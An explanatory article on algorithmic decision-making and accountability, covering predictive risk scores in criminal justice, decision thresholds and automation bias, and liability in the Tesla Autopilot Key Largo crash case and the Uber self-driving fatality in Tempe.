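# From decision support to algorithms that decide: self-driving cars, predictive justice and who answers for the harm

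## What it means for an algorithm to decide

Software takes part in decisions in two broad ways. In decision support, it informs or recommends, and a person makes the choice. In an automated decision, the software's output leads to an action with real effects on someone, without a person weighing the case first. Driving and criminal justice have both moved from support towards automation. A modern car may brake for a pedestrian before its driver has noticed anyone. A score computed from a defendant's record may strongly influence whether he awaits trial at home or in jail. *Ethics and algorithmic processes for decision making and decision support*, an AlgorithmWatch working paper by Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp, lists braking cars and the release of prisoners as instances of the same practice.

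Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, hold that only voluntary, conscious agents can answer for a decision, and that algorithms are not such agents. Saying that an algorithm "decides" is therefore shorthand for saying that its output is enough to bring about the action.

In the courts, such software is often called predictive justice, a term with two senses. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's draft glossary entry, *Predictive Justice*, covers forecasting both judicial outcomes and a person's future criminal behaviour. As an example of the first, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicts sentences, and in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* they call the experiment a failure in some regards. A lawyer can use such a forecast to advise a client. Most of the trouble over harm and blame arises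 with forecasts of criminal behaviour, because they can lead to someone being jailed.

### From parole tables to risk scores

Forecasts of conduct entered American justice through parole. In the early twentieth century the states gradually adopted indeterminate sentencing, which left the length of a prison term open. This gave prison administrators and parole boards wide discretion over release, as Harcourt (2003) recounts in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*. In Illinois in 1926, escaping prisoners murdered a deputy warden, and police searching his office found letters showing that he and other prominent officials had traded parole for cash and political favours. The governor appointed a commission of experts, and one of them, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, built a statistical table to predict who would succeed on parole. Stevenson and Cox (2026) tell the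 story at length in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*.

Burgess's method used twenty-one factors drawn from the records of some 3,000 paroled men. They included the type of offence, the work record, the neighbourhood and a "social type" such as gangster, hobo or ne'er-do-well. Each factor carried the same weight, so a clerk could score a prisoner by counting, without a computer. Nearly all the entries dated from around the time of sentencing. Only the prisoner's punishment record in prison could reflect any change in him since, so he could do little to improve his score.

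Several Illinois prisons introduced the table in 1933 to help decide parole, and no other state used such an instrument until the 1960s. Today, by Stevenson and Cox's count, courts in more than 1,000 counties use risk assessments to help decide bail and pretrial detention, and at least twenty-seven states use them in sentencing. The tools are more sophisticated now, but they follow the same principle as Burgess's table. Analysts look at past outcomes for people with certain features and convert them into a risk score, a number or category for how likely an outcome is, such as another arrest.

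Stevenson and Cox trace the idea to eugenic criminology, the doctrine that most crime comes from a class of people born inferior. Their evidence on Burgess is partly indirect (his membership of the American Eugenics Society and the categories he chose), and they explicitly decline to condemn today's tools for their origins. Their more useful point is that a risk score doesn't settle how to respond to it. "High risk" might mean a 45% chance of a new arrest within a year. A starving person alone in a room with someone else's sandwich is also at high risk of theft, but nobody would propose jail. An official could respond to the same score by detaining a person, feeding him or doing nothing, so somebody has to choose.

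### From cruise control to driverless cars

In December 1926, a Milwaukee newspaper announced the visit of a "phantom auto", a driverless car that somebody controlled by radio from another vehicle. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) mentions it as an early curiosity. The American defence research agency DARPA funded work on self-driving vehicles in the 1980s, but such cars became a realistic prospect on public roads only in the 2010s. Meanwhile, traffic law had been written for human drivers. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic provides that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver".

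Ordinary cars took over driving piece by piece. Cruise control regulates speed while the driver stays in active control. Chesterman calls this an automated function and reserves "autonomous" for a vehicle that can make decisions without the driver's input. Many partial arrangements fall between the two, and engineers needed names for them. SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, published a scale of six levels in 2014 and has revised it several times since.

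| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained part of the driving | Drives |
| 1 | Handles one part of the task, such as speed | Drives, with help |
| 2 | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Watches the road throughout and takes over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives and monitors the road | May look away, but must respond to a request to take over |
| 4 | Drives alone within set limits, and can bring the car to a stop if nobody takes over | Need not respond |
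| 5 | Drives alone without such limits | Nothing |

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, at level 3 or above. The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most when something goes wrong, because at level 3 the duty to monitor the road passes from the person to the machine. In practice the boundary is less clear than the table suggests. Chesterman points out that people with their hands off the wheel rarely stay attentive enough for long to serve as backup drivers, and he reports that several manufacturers therefore planned to skip level 3. A level describes the role that the design assigns to the driver, not whether the driver is fulfilling it. The written definitions of the upper levels have also needed work. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists, among that year's main changes, clearer language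 on the difference between levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support.

The scale also leaves out some of the clearest cases of a machine acting by itself. SAE International's 2016 edition excludes active safety systems from driving automation because they intervene only for a moment and don't change the driver's role. A car with automatic emergency braking can therefore stop for a pedestrian without any human choice and still be level 0. Systems that only warn the driver are also outside the scale, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), while at levels 3 to 5 crash avoidance is part of the driving system itself. The levels measure how much of the driving a system does over a sustained period, not whether a person made the decision that led to or averted a given crash.

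### The parts of a decision

Operations research offers a more precise way to analyse what it means for an algorithm to decide. Since the first half of the twentieth century, the field has used mathematical methods to help professionals with production, management and transport. Bellenguez and colleagues use a delivery round as their running example. A manager who plans a driver's route by hand tries to keep it short but cannot compare every possibility, so her route usually has some slack in it. An efficient algorithm removes that slack. The driver may lose the stop where he liked to eat lunch because the analysts chose distance or time as the quantity to minimise, even though nobody chose to take the stop from him.

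A decision process can be split into three roles, a scheme that goes back to Cummings and Bruni (2009) in *Collaborative Human–Automation Decision Making*. The *moderator* keeps the process moving, which includes noticing a problem and turning it into a question, such as how one van can serve every client in a day. The *generator* analyses the data and builds feasible solutions, and the *decider* picks one of them for action. Cummings and Bruni also gave each role five levels of collaboration between person and computer, so a system can be described by three numbers, with 125 possible combinations.

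A machine can take over any one component while people keep the others. If a program only alerts a parole office that a prisoner has become eligible, and staff still prepare the file and the board still rules, only the moderator is automated. Route software that offers a manager three rounds to choose from automates the generator. Burgess's table did part of the generator's work by helping a board compare release with continued custody. A company automates only the decider if staff draft several rosters by hand and a program adopts the cheapest. Emergency braking automates all three components, because the system detects an obstacle, evaluates the options and applies the brakes.

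At SAE level 2, the machine does most of this work from second to second, and the person keeps a veto. For Bellenguez and colleagues, a component is fully automatic only when the human has no veto left. But a veto is only as useful as the person's time and knowledge allow. A parole board with a week to study a thick file is better able to use its veto than a driver with one second to react.

Automation also changes when people make their choices. The more of the process a machine is to run without help, the more trade-offs the analysts must settle beforehand, including which data count and how the program searches for solutions. Reopening those questions at every run would waste the time the software was meant to save. Bellenguez and colleagues regard this as a change in the nature of the process, not only in its scale. One program serves many decision-makers, who disagree about how to model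 their work, and some of them join the organisation only after the analysts have designed the program. So the analysts design for the regular case and leave out what experienced managers know about the exceptions.

Their argument relies on reasoning and examples rather than measurement, and it can make the older way of deciding look better than it was. For example, the officials who sold parole in Illinois had a great deal of local knowledge. A fixed rule gives the same answer for the same inputs, and anyone with access to it can check it, which was much of its appeal in a discredited parole system.

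### From a probability to an action

One thing the analysts fix in advance is a number called the threshold. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) describes how many classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, work in two steps. The program computes a score for the case, then assigns a category according to which side of the threshold the score falls on. A further rule may tie an action to that category, such as detaining an offender or refusing a loan.

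Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is acting on a danger that was not there; a false negative is failing to act on one that was. Moving the threshold trades one for the other. To find the best place for it, let p be the probability of harm, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct choices cost nothing. If the system acts, it does so needlessly with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it holds back, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Acting is the cheaper course when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN, which rearranges to:

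p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Only the relative severity of the two kinds of error matters, so they need no common unit, just a judgement of how many errors of one kind are as bad as one of the other.

Suppose a car's designers judge that failing to brake for a pedestrian is 999 times as bad as braking for nothing. The car should then brake whenever the chance that someone is in its path exceeds a threshold of 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.1%. Of every 1,000 stops made right at that threshold, on average 999 will be needless and one will be for a person in the car's path. Needless braking jolts passengers and can cause the car behind to run into the back. Suppose a second team gives more weight to a smooth ride and sets the ratio at 99 to 1, which raises the threshold to 1%. Faced with a shape that has a 0.5% chance of being a person, the first car brakes and the second drives on, even though their sensors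 and predictions may be identical.

In an invented example, a court has 1,000 defendants awaiting trial, and the police would rearrest 200 of them if all went free. The software flags the 300 defendants whose scores exceed its threshold, and the court holds all of them.

| | Police would rearrest | Police would not rearrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag: the court holds | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| No flag: the court releases | 80 | 620 | 700 |
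| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The court wrongly holds 180 people and wrongly releases 80. The software identifies 60% of those whom the police would rearrest, but three of every five people detained are held by mistake. It sorts 740 defendants correctly, whereas a court that released everybody would be right about 800, so accuracy alone would count against using the tool. The table shows that 180 people are held needlessly to prevent 120 rearrests. Using the tool is therefore justified only if a wrongful release is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful detention.

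Any proposed threshold implies such a weighting, whether or not its backers state it. Stevenson and Cox discuss the view of the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who would allow preventive confinement only for people with a greater than 50% risk of serious violent crime in the immediate future. Under the formula, a threshold of 50% treats the two errors as equally bad. At 20%, one wrongful release counts as much as four wrongful detentions. The errors are also unequally visible, because the 80 wrongly released turn up in police records and perhaps in the newspapers, while none of the 180 wrongly detained can prove that he would have stayed out of trouble. An official who fears headlines therefore has a reason to lower the threshold, and the records will contain little evidence of the wrongful detentions that result.

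The formula assumes that p is a real probability, but Scantamburlo and colleagues caution that a score may not be one. They add that the error rates from a test carry over only if the new cases resemble the test cases; a pregnancy test tried on teenagers may perform differently on middle-aged women. Better data can reduce these measurement problems, but it cannot supply the ratio between the costs, which is a judgement of value. Designers must also set the threshold before the system goes into use, so they help decide every later case, whether it involves a pedestrian or a defendant.

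### When people follow the machine

In most courts, a judge still decides whether a person flagged by software is jailed. Scantamburlo and colleagues distinguish a classifier's output from the consequential decision that a person usually makes after consulting it, as when a doctor orders further tests because software has placed a patient in the "malignant tumour" category. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp likewise describe algorithmic results as statements of probability, which people then interpret. On this account, the threshold only determines what the software recommends, and the judge is free to override the recommendation.

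How freely a judge decides depends on what she does with the software's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, software might rate a defendant "high risk" because he missed court dates years ago, and his lawyer might then show that he was in hospital on those days, a fact the software never had. A judge who detains him anyway because of the rating shows automation bias. A judge who agrees with the software in 95 cases out of 100 is not necessarily biased, since the software may be right that often, or she may have reached the same view from the file. Such a high rate of agreement is still a reason to look more closely, and the most informative cases are those in which the software was wrong and the judge had the means to notice.

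Bellenguez and colleagues suggest how working conditions could reinforce the habit. Recommendations are meant to save time, which encourages people to accept them without much questioning, and a rigid interface can prevent users from making exceptions when they want to. The researchers also hypothesize a loss of ethical skill, in which experienced staff get out of practice at judging cases for themselves and newcomers never learn. If this hypothesis holds, the human check will be weakest in the places that have relied on software longest. When staff nearly always follow a score, it also becomes doubtful whether they or the score made the decision, and the law has its own test for this.

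### Three ways of answering for a decision

Bellenguez and colleagues define being responsible for a decision as being in charge of answering for it, whether by justifying it, amending it or bearing the consequences. In everyday speech, "responsibility" covers several duties, which can fall on different people. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to suffer punishment for harm, and it can exist without blame. A duty to explain requires someone to give reasons for the decision, even if it was correct and harmed nobody.

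Suppose the car with the 1% threshold estimates a 0.5% chance that a person is there, drives on, and kills that person. An engineer who chose the threshold for a smooth ride, knowing what it would mean on the road, may deserve blame. If the law makes the manufacturer pay for such deaths regardless of fault, the company owes damages even when every employee acted with care. A regulator may demand that the team explain how it arrived at 1%, and could have done so before anyone died. In the other example, the court might owe a statement of reasons to each of the 300 people it holds, though it owes none of them money and the judge has done nothing blameworthy.

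None of these duties can fall on the program. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp reject the idea that machines bear "causal responsibility". They hold that everyone who collected the data, chose the method, interpreted the result or acted on it shares responsibility for the output. Other writers see a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly be blamed for a harm because nobody controlled or foresaw what the machine did. Responsibility can also be neglected because people think it belongs to someone else. Bellenguez and colleagues divide it between the analysts who design a tool and the decision-makers who use it, and find cases that each group leaves to the other. For example, a judge may assume that the analyst has already allowed for an unusual defendant, when the analyst was relying on the judge to notice him.

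## Tesla's Autopilot and the Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, from his office in Boca Raton, about 100 miles away. He had switched on Autopilot, the driver-assistance package in the Tesla Model S he had bought earlier that year. He was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. He dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph, crossed a T-junction and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo suffered severe injuries.

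Insurance Journal reported that the lawsuit that followed, *Benavides v. Tesla*, led to the first federal jury verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot. McGee accepted that driving safely had been his job. The two sides disputed whether Tesla could share the liability when its system formally left the driver in charge.

### What Autopilot did and what it left to McGee

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts that both sides accepted. Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which held a set speed and kept a distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in the centre of its lane. This made it a level 2 system, so the driver still had to watch the road and respond to hazards. McGee testified that he knew the car would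 not stop for stop signs or traffic lights. The car also had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

Away from highways, the cruise control limited the car to 45 mph. McGee had pressed the accelerator to go faster, which suspends the speed control until the driver lifts his foot. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake, but Autosteer kept working. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when the pedal is pressed down by 20%, and that McGee never pressed it further. They disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled emergency braking.

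How far a driver presses the accelerator can matter. In a later crash in Texas, a Model 3 hit a family's home and killed a grandmother. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had pushed the accelerator all the way down and so "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. On Card Sound Road, control was split between the car, which was steering, and McGee, who was setting the speed with his foot while he looked at the floor.

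The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car sounded no alarm and did not apply its emergency brakes, though both systems could work at up to 90 mph. Autopilot disengaged and displayed a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before impact. At 62 mph, that was about 150 feet from the Tahoe. McGee conceded that anyone watching the road would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, away.

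To detect inattentive drivers, the car measured the turning force on the steering wheel and sounded warnings if the driver's hands seemed to be off it. A driver who ignored the warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until he shifted the car into park and back into drive. McGee collected 23 strikeouts in three months and often restarted the system this way. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla had records of this misuse but had not significantly restricted his access to Autopilot.

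### The case for a defect

The plaintiffs relied on strict liability, which covers harm from a defective product regardless of fault. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. A design fails the first if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, including when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, notes that Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to consider the case under both tests.

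The plaintiffs' experts named three features that the car lacked. Geofencing would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera would have checked that the driver was watching, and a broader braking system would have stopped the car for obstacles outside its lane.

Good evidence supported the argument about roads. Tesla's owner's manual stated that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road had two lanes, no central divider and few lights, and pedestrians often used it, yet Tesla let drivers switch Autopilot on there. The car must have been able to distinguish the two kinds of road, because it applied the 45 mph limit only away from highways. After investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether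 drivers were paying attention, but Tesla did not respond.

McGee's strikeouts supported the argument about monitoring because they showed that a driver who ignored a warning could end the penalty by moving the gear selector twice. Tesla could also cite them as proof that he had repeatedly ignored warnings.

The case on braking was weaker. The Tahoe stood straight ahead of the car but beyond the end of the road, outside any lane. One of the plaintiffs' own experts, Alan Moore, acknowledged that he had never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have activated. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business federation filed in support of Tesla's appeal, adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane would also brake for phantom threats. A designer could reasonably accept some missed obstacles to avoid such false positives. This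 objection has little force against a longer lockout after a strikeout, because a lockout would not make the car brake.

### The case for a reckless driver

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) blamed the crash entirely on McGee because he was speeding in the dark, was on the phone, and kept his foot on the accelerator while he felt around on the floor. Tesla argued that no car on sale anywhere in 2019 would have prevented the collision, and that carmakers cannot insure the world against reckless drivers.

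McGee's statements supported this defence. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and later agreed that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. Moore conceded that McGee might have crashed in the same way without Autopilot. Other drivers have run that stop sign in cars that had no such system.

On causation, the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. Their other expert, Mary Cummings, thought he had stopped paying attention because he expected the car to compensate, though she admitted that he might have been distracted anyway. She also made a more concrete argument, based on a recall that Tesla carried out later, after federal regulators had criticised Autopilot. If the recall's changes had been in place, she said, the system would "probably" have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day. That is a reasonable inference from 23 strikeouts.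 It doesn't settle what he would have done with the phone while driving by hand, although a driver who has to steer has a more pressing reason to look up.

Tesla's comparison with other cars of 2019 is also not decisive, because Florida law judges a design by the "scientific and technical knowledge" of the time of manufacture. Engineers can know how to build a feature before any company sells it, so the absence of a rival product is evidence about what was feasible but doesn't prove that no alternative was possible.

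### The name and the promises

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had taught its customers to trust the car too much. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla had released a partly staged commercial claiming that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Elon Musk, the chief executive, said in 2016 that the radar would make the car brake for anything dense in its path, even an object the cameras could not recognise. Two days before the crash, he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later judged the word "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Other manufacturers mostly used more modest words such as "assist".

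The evidence linking these promises to McGee is weak in places. Nobody produced evidence that he had seen the commercial, and he did not think that Musk's claims had influenced his purchase. He said his ideas about Autopilot came from information in the car and probably from online videos, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel. Cummings had no study showing that the name confused people. In a survey on possible confusion that Tesla had commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) believed the car could drive itself.

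Unlike those drivers, McGee knew that the car was not self-driving, but he mistakenly believed that with Autopilot on, it would stop for a parked vehicle. A survey question about whether a car can "drive itself" would not detect this narrower belief. The belief is arguably more dangerous, because a driver who holds it can accept that he is legally in charge and still feel safe looking away for a few seconds.

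The plaintiffs originally also sued for negligent misrepresentation, but they tried the case only on strict liability, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group that supports Tesla on appeal. Jurors could consider Tesla's marketing statements when they assessed the design and the warnings, but they did not decide whether a carmaker is liable simply for giving its product a misleading name.

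### The verdict and its arithmetic

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, a figure given in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Of this, $70 million was for Angulo and the remaining $59 million was for the death of Benavides. Tesla owed only its own share of these compensatory damages:

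0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

That gave $23.1 million to Angulo and $19.5 million to Benavides's estate. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than make up for a loss. The total was $242.6 million, usually rounded to $243 million. Some early coverage, including entries in Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, put the verdict at $329 million, which matches the full $129 million plus the punitive award. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs had also offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million, as Fortune (2025) reported, but Tesla had refused.

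The division of fault is the important part of the verdict for a level 2 system. Tesla's manual, its on-screen messages and the industry's own guidance all made the driver responsible for watching the road, and the jury accepted that McGee had failed to do so. It still assigned a third of the fault to Tesla, which had decided long before he dropped his phone where Autopilot would run and how easily a driver could cancel a strikeout.

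The 33% is the jurors' judgement of Tesla's share of the fault. It covers the company's conduct as a whole, with no separate figures for the roads, the monitoring and the brakes. It doesn't mean that Autopilot caused a third of the danger, or show whether people drive more safely with the system or without it. It also doesn't bind the next jury, which may hear about a different driver under another state's law.

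Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside, and in February 2026 she refused. She held that the trial evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision. TechCrunch's *Tesla loses bid to overturn $243M Autopilot verdict* quotes her statement that Tesla's arguments were virtually the same as those she had already rejected.

### The appeal

Tesla took the case to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), and its allies filed supporting briefs. The Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups argue that ordinary consumers in 2019 did not expect a car to overrule a driver who was pressing the accelerator, and that nobody needs a warning about the obvious danger of distracted driving. They also argue that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety technology without others, which would discourage companies from offering any. A manufacturers' association makes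 a similar argument, according to Kang (2026) in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*.

Much of the plaintiffs' case was that Tesla let people use driver assistance on roads that Tesla itself considered unsuitable. A manufacturer could respond by restricting the feature without withdrawing it, so the fear about innovation is less persuasive than it would be if the plaintiffs had objected to driver assistance itself.

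Tesla has a stronger argument on punitive damages. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its courts compare to manslaughter, whereas strict liability requires no proof of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation points out that this jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability, so the appeal judges have little to show how it got from finding a defect to awarding punitive damages. In 2025, a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, on evidence that the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Tesla argues that the federal court must follow that decision because the facts are essentially the same.

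Tesla also wants a new trial because it says the jury heard prejudicial evidence about Musk's predictions, other crashes and the company's handling of data from McGee's car. Its motion relied on Bloom's earlier finding that Tesla had not acted in bad faith over the data. But Electrek reports that in October 2025, two months after the motion, Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations because an independent researcher had recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

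If the verdict on liability survives, the court may still reduce the award. Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and Tesla argues that the cap should be based only on its share of the compensatory damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support that reading. If the cap were based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million, well above the jury's punitive award. Tesla also argues that the Constitution allows punitive damages no greater than compensatory damages.

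| Possible result | Compensatory ($ million) | Punitive ($ million) | Tesla pays ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | 42.6 | 200.0 | 242.6 |
| Three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.8 | 170.4 |
| One-to-one ratio | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.2 |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| Reversal for Tesla | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tesla has separately asked for lower compensatory damages, which would reduce its share to about $23 million. With the three-to-one cap alone, it would still pay well over the $60 million it refused.

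In September 2026, the plaintiffs responded that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car had led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was again blaming the driver's recklessness and asking the judges to throw out the verdict.

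### Settlements and the open question about the name

Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. Since the Key Largo verdict, it has more often avoided juries, settling at least four more Autopilot lawsuits, including one over the death of a teenager in California, according to Electrek. In June 2026 it settled a case about a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, its more advanced driver-assistance package.

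A settlement in September 2026 ended a case that could have tested whether the name "Autopilot" misleads consumers. In February 2023 Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez was travelling at about 70 mph on a Californian motorway, with Autopilot engaged, when his Model S hit a fire engine parked across the lanes. He died, and his brother Caleb was seriously injured. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of selling a defective car and of misleading consumers through the name and Musk's public statements. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed their claim that Tesla had concealed facts but allowed the claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. He considered the name misleading in itself and ruled that Musk's statements could support a claim. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports these details in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) and credits the ruling with pushing Tesla to settle.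 That is plausible, but the terms are confidential, and a company can settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial without accepting blame.

Chhabria's ruling only allowed the claim to proceed. A jury would still have had to decide whether the brothers relied on what Tesla told them and whether that reliance led to the crash. Buyers who were never in a crash have a simpler complaint, that they paid for abilities the car did not have. A group of California consumers is suing Tesla on that basis over Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Fintool reported that Tesla had appealed to the Ninth Circuit after a court allowed the consumers to sue as a class.

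## Uber's test car and the death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was doing all the driving, and the woman in the driver's seat was there to catch its mistakes. McGee, by contrast, was supposed to be driving with the car's help. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) calls the Tempe crash the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car.

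Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system that was still in development. According to the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber was aiming for level 4. On routes the company had mapped, the system drove at up to 45 mph, steering, changing lanes and stopping at lights. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. At the time of the crash, she was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile loop, and the system had been driving for 19 minutes without a break.

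### The last six seconds

The car carried eight radars, a set of cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser light. None of them reported a fault. The radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then had to label her as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and predict where she would go. The NTSB reconstructed its output from the car's own data:

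| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
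| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's lane; alert sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The software predicted where an object would go from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal that came with its label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software treated the object as new and did not use its history. An object newly labeled "other" therefore had neither a history nor a goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

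Herzberg was walking from the central median towards the right-hand side of the road. A few successive positions would have shown that she was about to cross the car's path, but each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a stationary object in another lane. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software used the goal attached to that label to predict that she would move along the road instead of across it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking, but three-tenths of a second later that was no longer possible.

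The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk. It could still have used her measured speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it had continuously labelled her a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed mid-block. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

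The car did lose about 6 mph during those seconds, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When it detected one, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but she received no alert that it had begun.

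If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. As a result, Vasquez received her first warning 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it feared false alarms, which would have made the car manoeuvre violently for hazards that did not exist. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study from the same investigation, describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. In terms of the threshold rule, Uber treated a false positive as serious and a false negative as minor, because it assumed the operator would catch whatever the software missed.

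The fear of needless braking was reasonable. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The report does not give the number that followed a sudden stop. But false alarms are a much weaker reason for not braking hard after the one-second delay, because by then the software had checked the hazard and still predicted a collision, and a slower impact would have given Herzberg a better chance of surviving.

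However, the lost second was probably not decisive. If deceleration builds up at 5 m/s³, the brakes need 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², but the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Within its braking limits, the car could have hit Herzberg more slowly but could not have stopped. There was a better opportunity to prevent the crash earlier, while the software was still changing its classification of her.

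The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could warn a driver about a pedestrian and brake automatically. Uber disabled it whenever the automated driving system was on. Both companies considered the two incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

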